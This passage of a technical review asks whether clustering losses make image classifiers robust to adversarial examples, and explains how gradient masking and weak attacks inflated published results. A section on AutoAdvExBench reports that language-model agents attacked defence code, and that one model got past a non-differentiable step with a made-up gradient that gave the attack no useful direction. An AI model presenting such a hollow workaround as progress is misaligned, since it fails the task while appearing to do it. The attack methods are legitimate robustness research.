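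Alfarra and colleagues recognised that the radius is inversely proportional to L and chose to work on the numerator. Magnet loss measures distances relative to the spread of the clusters, so enlarging the features alone cannot lower it. However, nothing in the loss limits how abruptly the features change from one cluster to another. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* points out that a smaller L also shrinks the distances between features, so training methods that control the Lipschitz constant have to increase the ratio of these distances to L, not just reduce L.

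When nothing limits L, a network can remain vulnerable to strong attacks, as two recent experiments show. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, the accuracy of nearest-prototype classifiers on top of ordinary networks essentially collapsed on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.20. In *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) reserved a separate block of feature coordinates for each class and penalised activity outside it. Their proof of what they call certified robustness perturbs the feature rather than the image, so it does not involve L. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, their network did better than an ordinary one under random noise and one-step FGSM, but about the same under 20-step PGD.

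### From the theorem to the experiments

Proposition 1 limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, but Alfarra and colleagues attacked their image classifiers with ℓ∞ perturbations, mostly of up to 8/255 per value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An image needs a certified radius above 1.74 for the proposition to cover every perturbation of up to 8/255 per value. In the example with radius 4/L, L must be below 2.3.

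With L = 100 and a radius of 0.04, the guarantee covers a change of about ten brightness levels to a single value. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers less than a fifth of a level per value.

Alfarra and colleagues gave no certified radii for their CIFAR-10 network, so the only evidence for ClusTR's robustness on that dataset is its performance under attack. Finding L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so in practice researchers use estimates and bounds. Alfarra and colleagues computed radii only for a three-layer network with 20 hidden units, trained on two synthetic two-class datasets. They compared Magnet loss from a random start with Magnet loss after a warm start. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the warm start gave larger radii. This supports using a warm start, but it doesn't show that clustering increases the radius, because the comparison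 didn't include a network trained with cross-entropy alone.

### Do robust networks have clustered features?

Alfarra and colleagues were also motivated by an earlier observation that adversarially trained networks tend to group images of the same class together in feature space. They designed ClusTR to train for this grouping, hoping that robustness would follow. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the observation alone can't support it, because the clusters could be a by-product of adversarial training rather than a cause of robustness. Adversarial training also teaches the network to give an attacked image the same label as the original, which directly discourages it from amplifying small changes to the image.

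The kind of clusters a robust network has also matters. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, such as the activation functions. This left a linear map with one vector of input weights per class, and they measured the cosine between each pair of these vectors. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the cosines were close to 1 among the six animal classes and among the four vehicle classes, but close to −1 between animals and vehicles. Ordinary networks lacked this clear grouping.

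A stripped-down network only roughly approximates the original, so Bai and colleagues also checked the class centres in the original feature space. Related classes again lay closer together in the robust networks. This clustering groups whole classes, such as cats with dogs, whereas the Max-Mahalanobis loss places every pair of class centres equally far apart. Bai and colleagues also tried strengthening the grouping with a penalty, but they added it to adversarial training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clustering.

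Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, followed a related kind of similarity through training. They recorded how much each feature value contributes to a class's score, averaged these contributions over attacked images of the class, and compared classes by cosine. The sum of the positive cosines is high when classes rely on the same features, as cars and trucks might both rely on wheels. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave these results:

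| Point in training | Sharing between classes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The network was most robust when its classes shared features the most. Ordinary networks shared features less than adversarially trained ones did, but the comparison is looser because Wei and colleagues measured the ordinary networks on clean images. Sharing can't fully explain robustness, since the network shared more at epoch 10 than at the end of training, yet was less robust.

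Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with a small linear model of three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. For example, a wheel raises a car's truck score, which adds to the training loss, but it also helps to rule out a frog. They proved that giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight of the class's own feature, makes correct classification under attack more likely. They also proved that adversarial training with a large enough perturbation budget drops the shared features anyway.

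A clustering loss that pushes all classes apart might discourage shared features in the same way. Wei and colleagues did not test such a loss, so this possibility is only a reason to doubt that more separation always makes a network more robust.

### Collapsed clusters that give no protection

A better test of the causal claim is to attack a network that has excellent clusters but no adversarial training. Ordinary training can produce such networks through neural collapse, in which features tend to shrink onto their class averages late in training. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well past the point where the networks fit every training image, and then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

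Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters. PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, and it moved the features to another class instead of just scattering them. They ended up pointing in nearly the same direction as that class's centre, even though the centres of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are about 96° apart. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. When they targeted the attack to turn each class into the next one, it succeeded every time.

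The attacks succeeded even on training images, where the features were best clustered, so their success can't be explained by neural collapse being much weaker on test images, as Su and colleagues confirm it is. Nearly every training feature was close to its own class centre and far from the boundaries with other classes, yet a tiny change in the image could still move its feature into another cluster. Papyan and colleagues had seen robustness improve as collapse progressed, but a network can become more robust and still be easy to fool at 8/255.

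Adversarial training also produced collapse, but here the clean and attacked training images formed the same arrangement of class centres, and a nearest-centre classifier built on those features was robust. Networks trained with TRADES were robust too, yet their features stayed roughly ten times further from collapse than those of adversarially trained networks. Collapsed clusters are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a training method based on neural collapse, reaches the same conclusion and treats robustness as something to measure separately from compactness.

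These results don't settle what an explicit clustering loss does. Training with magnet loss might produce a network that stretches distances less, even if the final clusters look similar. That would be an effect of the training process, and tight clusters would not be evidence of it.

### Clusters in the images themselves

Theorists have found firmer links between clustering and robustness by studying the data before a network processes it. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask which data allow a robust classifier to exist. They assume that the images lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and that the attacker can move each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε.

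If a classifier makes errors on at most a share p of the data under attacks of size ε, then at least one class provably has at least a share 1 − p of its images in a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε). Here n is the number of input values and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This holds because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about one part in 10^141 of its volume.

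Concentration alone isn't enough, because two classes could concentrate in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, with at most a share q of each class's images within 2ε of the regions where the other classes concentrate. Then there is a classifier whose error under attack is at most p + q. These clusters consist of images, while a clustering loss moves only features, so the theorem doesn't directly justify such a loss. It also doesn't give a general method for finding the classifier.

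Training on clustered data doesn't always find a robust network, even when one exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studied two-layer networks on data with k clusters in d dimensions, divided between two classes. For this data, there is a network that withstands any ℓ2 perturbation up to √d/8 on nearly all inputs. But as the number of clusters grows, the solutions that gradient-based training favours stop being robust to perturbations on the scale of √d.

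Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the difference to what each unit in the network responds to. In their version, the cluster centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the images vary little around them. A classifier whose units respond to the average of all the centres in a class fails at a perturbation of about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters, which is 0.32 for ten clusters. A classifier whose units each respond to a single cluster withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

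Averaging is fragile for much the same reason that linear models are. An attacker can take a small step of length a against each of the k clusters at once. Because the steps are perpendicular, their combined length is only a√k, but they change the score k times as much as one step does.

Min and Vidal conjectured that ordinary training finds the averaging solution, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved it in a slightly different setting in *Feature Averaging*. Their proof assumes k clusters in d dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length √d and Gaussian noise around them. It also assumes very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. Under these assumptions, gradient descent trains a network that is almost perfectly accurate on clean data but has close to zero accuracy under attacks of radius on the order of √(d/k). The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which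 is far from realistic, but the averaging also appeared in an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem with finer labels. When they labeled each example with its cluster instead of just its class, gradient descent provably produced a network that learned the clusters separately and was robust up to a radius on the order of √d. Finer labels also helped on real images. The researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and a ResNet18 trained on the ten original labels distinguished the groups more robustly under PGD than one trained on the two group labels.

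This gives some support to losses such as Magnet that let a class keep several clusters, and suggests caution about pulling a varied class onto a single centre. The support is indirect because ClusTR finds its clusters by running k-means on the network's own features, while Li and colleagues supplied the true clusters. Even supplying the true clusters does not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues built one that identifies every cluster with almost no loss on clean data but still fails at a radius on the order of √(d/k), because each of its units mixes its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in the class.

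## How can a weak attack make a vulnerable model look robust?

Theory has not established whether a clustering loss makes a network robust, so the evidence for these losses comes from failed attacks. A failed attack proves little, because it may have missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare testing a defence to proving a theorem, since the tester tries only a handful of attacks but wants to establish that no attacker can succeed. They argue that readers should assume a new defence is not robust until its evaluation gives them good reason to think otherwise.

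An attack can be weak because it is badly set up. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness results are particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence whose developers had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps only just reach from the original image to the edge of the budget, so the attack has no room to change direction. Running more steps easily fixes this, but it may not help if the gradients are misleading.

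### Gradient masking

PGD chooses each step using only the gradient of the loss at the current image. If that gradient is zero, or is unrelated to the loss a short distance away, PGD stays put or moves in unhelpful directions, even when there are adversarial examples nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the attack fail even though the network is as vulnerable as before.

Some defences mask gradients by design. K-winners-take-all, which Tramèr and colleagues examined, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless for guiding an attack. The published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. When Croce and Hein attacked the network with a random search that uses no gradients, accuracy fell to 20.4%.

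Distance-based classifiers can mask gradients without anyone intending it. In the Max-Mahalanobis arrangement for CIFAR-10, the class centres have length 10 and lie about 14.9 apart, so the squared distance between any two is about 222. The network's logits (the inputs to the softmax) are the negative squared distances from the image's feature to the centres. If a frog image's feature sits exactly on the frog centre, its logit is 0 for frog and about −222 for every other class.

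Tramèr and colleagues found almost this pattern in a trained network, with the largest logit near 0 and the others near −200. Their paper writes the logits as plain distances, but that would put the other logits at only about −15, so the measured values fit squared distances.

The softmax turns a logit of −222 into a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores each wrong-class probability as exactly 0 and the probability of frog as exactly 1. Write z_i for the logit of class i, p_i for its probability and y for the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

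$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every term in the gradient now has a factor of zero, so the gradient is zero. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image never changes and the evaluator records it as robust.

The flat region is large. A wrong class's probability becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic once its logit is about 104 below the top one. As a feature moves in a straight line from the frog centre to the truck centre, the gap between the two logits shrinks steadily from 222 to zero at the halfway point, where the prediction changes. The gap drops below 104 only after the feature has covered about 27% of the distance, so PGD's random start would have to move the feature that far before the attack had a nonzero gradient to follow.

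Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the gradient and leave every prediction unchanged. Croce and Hein tried rescaling on another published CIFAR-10 network, which had 81.3% clean accuracy. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

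### Choosing a better objective

Rescaling is not always enough. On the Max-Mahalanobis network, Tramèr and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy only from 24% to 18%. This may be partly because all nine wrong classes are equally far from the frog centre, so a feature starting there is pushed by the rescaled cross-entropy gradient towards the average of all the centres, which is the origin. On that path the classes tie only at the origin, a distance of 10, whereas a feature moving straight towards the truck centre would reach the boundary after about 7.5.

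The evaluator can avoid the softmax altogether by using a margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so confident predictions do not wipe it out. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient too. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the scale by dividing by another difference between logits:

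$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true logit is 0 and the next two are −200 and −220, the loss is −200/220, or about −0.91. Dividing all three logits by 100 gives the same value. In Croce and Hein's comparison across 43 networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR on the same network, and never more than 5 points lower.

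Another improvement is to target each wrong class in turn. An untargeted attack tends to pursue whichever wrong class looks closest at the start, and it can get stuck even when it could have reached a different one. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy under the targeted version of their DLR attack than under the untargeted version for 35 of 36 networks, with a difference of 12.5 points in one case.

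For a nearest-centre classifier, the most direct approach is to attack the rule that makes the decision. Tramèr and colleagues picked a wrong class t and used gradient descent on the image x′ to minimise

$$\|f(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

where f(x′) is the image's feature and μ_t is the centre of class t. They repeated this for each wrong class, and it broke the Max-Mahalanobis defence. The pull on the feature is 2(μ_t − f(x′)), which is strongest when the feature is far from its target, just where cross-entropy had no gradient at all.

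An attack that uses distances can still have a poor objective. Pang and colleagues had already adapted PGD to their own loss, but their untargeted version pushed the feature away from the centre of its own class. In the earlier example, with the frog centre at (3, 0) and the truck centre at (−3, 0), moving a frog's feature from (3, 0) to (9, 0) raises the loss from 0 to 18 but takes the feature further from the truck centre. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. This objective is inconsistent, so even a perfect optimiser could fail to cause a misclassification.

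It is also easy to run the wrong attack by accident. *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, the code page for Pang and colleagues' method, tells users who want an adaptive attack to replace the attack library's cross-entropy loss by hand.

When no objective gives useful gradients, an attacker can use a method that doesn't need them, such as random search, which tries random changes to the input and keeps those that help. Random search worked well against k-winners-take-all, but it is often weaker than gradient-based attacks when the gradients are useful. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, random search reduced accuracy to 53.1%, while the gradient-based targeted DLR attack reduced it to 44.3%.

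### AutoAttack

Each of these remedies adds choices that the evaluator can get wrong. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient steps on cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Gradient steps on DLR, one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | Under 12 points |
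| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search using only the network's scores | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

The last column gives the largest gap between that attack's result and the best of the four on the same network. APGD-CE's 89-point gap was on a Max-Mahalanobis network, as expected from the vanishing gradient.

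APGD (Auto-PGD) adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, so that it searches widely before smaller steps refine the best point. Each step also carries over part of the previous move. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

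Of the other two attacks, FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, which sometimes works despite masking. Square Attack uses no gradients and was usually the strongest of the four on MNIST. Two attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images, so combining them lowers the robustness estimate further.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points. Its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only 3 points, to 44.0%.

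AutoAttack soon became the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Warning signs and their limits

Some results should make a reader suspect the attack:

- Accuracy stays well above chance at a very large budget. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which means 10% on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with a published accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget. They brought its accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the published 57% to under 5%.
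- A one-step attack fools the network on images where a multi-step attack fails. The multi-step attack has more chances, so something must be leading it astray.
- Attacks without gradients do better than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the evaluator adds steps or random restarts, which means the original attack had not finished its search.
- Rescaling the logits changes the measured robustness, although it changes none of the network's predictions.
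- A method without adversarial training beats a strong adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one collection of networks partly because its 30.4% at ε = 0.02 was higher than the 27.8% of an adversarially trained model.

An evaluation can be bad even if it shows none of these signs. Pang and colleagues checked for several of them. They ran PGD with 50, 100 and 200 steps, repeated it from random starting points, and found that accuracy had levelled off by 50 steps. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy under untargeted SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, but it stayed above the 24.8% they measured with white-box PGD. They concluded that the robustness was real and did not come from gradient masking, but the attack on the centres then broke the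 defence.

Repeating a search with a poor objective mostly gives the same poor answer. Estimating the gradient from the model's outputs helps when the computed gradients are wrong, but not when the loss is a poor guide to misclassification. Such checks remain common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites the finding that attacks grow stronger with more steps as evidence against gradient masking, though it also reports results under AutoAttack.

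Adaptive attacks are meant to close this gap, but an attack described as adaptive can still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with some adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. The defences' developers had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

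### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing the attack itself, by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. Their binarization test works on one image at a time:

1. Sample many slightly changed copies of the image from well inside the budget, and others from its outer edge.
2. Run all the copies through the original network, without its last layer, to get their features.
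3. Train a new two-class final layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's. If extreme logits weakened the original attack, they will then weaken it here too.
5. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a competent attack should find one.
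6. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how hard the problem was.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. A score no better than random guessing is strong evidence that the attack is weak. For Pang and colleagues' nearest-centre classifier, Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test by assigning one class centre to the inner copies and another to the edge copies, then training a linear layer to map the features to these centres.

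They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

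Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but its developers had set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot detect this mistake because the new classifier's initial prediction is always correct. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

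Passing the test is therefore necessary, but it doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough for the original network. If the attack fails, the defence may still be strong, but its evaluation gives no reason for confidence. Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, so even stronger attacks may exist.

### When AutoAttack is misled

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) fooled AutoAttack using ordinary components. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and put a small image-denoising network in front of it. They then trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. The combined network is fully differentiable, and the front end has a shortcut connection of the kind that normally helps gradients flow.

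An undefended ResNet-18 had 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under PGD. With the front end, its accuracy was 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Square Attack reduced it to 1%, so the full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, would have shown that the model was vulnerable in this case.

Square Attack was a less reliable safeguard when the classifier behind the front end had been adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. The three gradient-based attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, and adding Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%. But the front end barely changes an image, so an attacker can ignore it, build adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and feed those to the whole network. This simple attack lowered accuracy to 15.2%, so AutoAttack's estimate was almost 26 points too high.

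Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks and picked one at random for each query. Accuracy was 90.8% under an extended version of AutoAttack and 18.2% under the attack that bypasses the front end. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, and AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects one, though Boytsov and colleagues found this message easy to miss. The results did show the usual warning signs, as accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the image completely, and gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones on single networks.

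### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Large language models have made that less certain. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of 75 defence implementations, to test whether a language model can do this work alone. Of these, 51 come from code released with research papers or from other people's reimplementations, and 24 are cleaned-up versions written as exercises for a self-study course.

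The model gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within that budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images. The benchmark's agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, carries out a one-step attack, and extends that to a multi-step attack.

In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, produced a working one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. Masked gradients were a major obstacle. In one case, the model got past a non-differentiable step by writing a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a multi-step attack stalled on misleading gradients, the model never found the right fix.

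No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Pang and colleagues' code for the Max-Mahalanobis loss also uses TensorFlow 1.

By July 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the defences in research code, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

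## What happened when clustering defences met stronger attacks?

In 2020, two groups re-tested clustering defences that had come out the year before. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack against the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, and Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from three different methods. The published robust accuracies ranged from about 25% to 64%, and all fell below 1% under the new attacks.

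These networks are not robust at the budgets tested. Anyone can confirm this by feeding them the adversarial examples that the stronger attacks found and seeing the wrong labels. It is less clear why the earlier attacks missed so many adversarial examples, and the reason differs between defences.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images with this loss, which pulls each feature towards a fixed centre for its class. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, the network kept 24.8% accuracy. The same architecture kept 3.6% after training with cross-entropy and 4.3% with the older centre loss. With class centres placed at random instead of as far apart as possible, it kept 18.4%. Pang and colleagues took these results to mean that dense clusters make a network more robust and that well-spaced centres help further. A 110-layer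 network kept 31.4%, which they took as a sign that networks trained with this loss benefit from extra layers.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to under 0.5% by pulling each image's feature towards every wrong centre in turn. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to reduce the accuracy of the publicly available 110-layer network from 93.52% to 0.00%. Accuracy was still 89.48% when AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack ran alone, so the other attacks caused nearly all of the drop.

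Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the original evaluation had no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its PGD attack maximised cross-entropy. But Pang and colleagues describe an adaptive attack and state that their white-box results for this loss come from it. Croce and Hein's results support Pang and colleagues' account. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the 110-layer network, with 100 steps and five restarts, accuracy stayed at about 86%. An attack that left only 31.4% must have used a better objective than cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues may have been working from an earlier version of the paper.

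The adaptive attack had a different flaw. Pang and colleagues wrote down two objectives that an untargeted attack could maximise. Write z for the image's feature, μ_y for the centre of its true class and μ_r for the centre of the closest rival class. The own-centre objective is the squared distance from the true centre, and the difference objective subtracts the squared distance to the rival:

$$\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_r\|^2$$

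Pang and colleagues noted that the own-centre objective works better for lowering the network's confidence in the true class, while the difference objective works better for causing a wrong prediction. They used the own-centre objective for PGD, even though robust accuracy is based on wrong predictions.

As the earlier two-class example showed, the own-centre objective can push a feature the wrong way. It can also waste the attack's steps. The ten centres differ from one another along only nine independent directions in feature space. If a feature moves at right angles to all nine, its squared distance to every centre changes by the same amount, so the nearest centre stays the same. A feature of 256 numbers, for example, has 247 independent directions of this kind. The own-centre objective rewards movement along any of them, although none can change the prediction. In the difference objective,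 the effects of these movements cancel out, and the gradient with respect to the feature is μ_r − μ_y, which points from the true centre towards the rival.

The margin loss serves the same purpose as the difference objective, because this network's logits are negative squared distances. Tramèr and colleagues had left running ordinary PGD with the margin loss as an exercise for their readers. When Croce and Hein ran it, using 100 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts, the 110-layer network's accuracy fell to 0.54%. On this architecture, accuracy under PGD was about 86% with cross-entropy, 31% with the own-centre objective and 0.5% with the margin loss.

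Pang and colleagues also ran a targeted version of PGD, and its failure is harder to explain. It minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre, as the attack by Tramèr and colleagues did, but it left 26.6% accuracy on the 32-layer network. The most likely reason is the number of targets. Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class and counted an image as correctly classified only if all the attempts failed, whereas Pang and colleagues describe an attack with a single target label. An attack that cannot move a frog image to the ship centre within the budget may still be able to move it to the cat centre. Too few steps are a less likely cause, since Pang and colleagues found that accuracy had levelled off by 50 steps.

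Their own results with the Carlini-Wagner attack already made the 24.8% look doubtful. This attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and they did use the difference objective for it. The changes it found had an average ℓ2 length of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the cross-entropy network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, 0.17 is less than one brightness level per value, while the budget allows eight. Real perturbations are uneven, so this doesn't prove that they fit within the budget. But by this measure, the network is much closer to an ordinary one than to an adversarially trained one.

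The loss may still have a small real effect. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes more than twice as large as for the cross-entropy network, although a stronger attack might narrow that difference. The network also kept 69.3% accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, against 52.0% with cross-entropy. The noise test doesn't search for adversarial examples, so the later attacks do not affect that result. Tramèr and colleagues cautioned that some of the techniques behind the defences they broke might improve robustness. Showing this convincingly would require a strong adaptive evaluation, which the comparison between random and well-spaced centres does not provide. Its results, 18.4% and 24.8%, may only reflect how well a poorly targeted attack works on each network.

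Both re-tests used CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Pang and colleagues measured 16.5% accuracy for the 110-layer network under untargeted PGD with 50 steps. That figure depends on the same own-centre objective, so there is little reason to trust it more than their CIFAR-10 results.

### Prototype conformity loss

The prototype conformity loss pulls features towards a learned prototype of their own class and pushes them away from the others. Mustafa and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If no allowed perturbation can move a feature by more than some distance λ, and the closest features of different classes are more than 2λ apart, then a decision boundary can separate the classes under every allowed perturbation. The argument is reasonable, but the loss only widens the gap between classes and does not limit λ.

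Their 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial examples, had 90.5% clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, its accuracy fell to 27.2% under PGD and 32.6% under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Adding PGD examples to the training set raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the public 110-layer network at 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. They don't specify whether this network was adversarially trained. It probably wasn't, because the published accuracy they cite, 32.32%, doesn't exactly match any of the main results but is closest to the 32.6% for the network trained without adversarial examples. The adversarially trained versions all kept more than 41% under the iterative attacks at this budget. If the network was adversarially trained, the result is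 even worse for the clustering loss.

The original attack was too short. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which can reach the perturbation limit only if every step goes in the same direction. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the same cross-entropy loss and relative step size, but with 100 steps and five restarts, and measured 17.0% accuracy. With steps of 2ε, accuracy fell to 4.4%.

Such large steps usually weaken PGD. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack was about 1.5 points higher with large steps than with small ones. Croce and Hein suggest that when large steps work much better, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for following gradients. PGD with large steps then works more like a random search partly guided by the gradient.

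Changing the objective made almost no difference for this defence. With the margin loss, the same two step sizes left accuracy at 18.3% and 4.4%. This explains why the adaptive attack by Mustafa and colleagues lowered accuracy under PGD only from 27.2% to 27.1%. They changed the objective to the sum of cross-entropy and their own loss, using the learned prototypes, but the attack's main weakness was its short search.

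Targeting each wrong class separately removed most of the remaining robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was 4.5% under the untargeted DLR attack and 1.1% under the targeted version. Combining the four attacks in AutoAttack lowered it to 0.28%.

Mustafa and colleagues had looked for masked gradients in three ways, and their network passed each time:

- **Multi-step attacks did better than one-step attacks.** FGSM left 67.7% accuracy and PGD left 27.2%. This shows that following the gradient for longer helped, but not that ten steps were enough.
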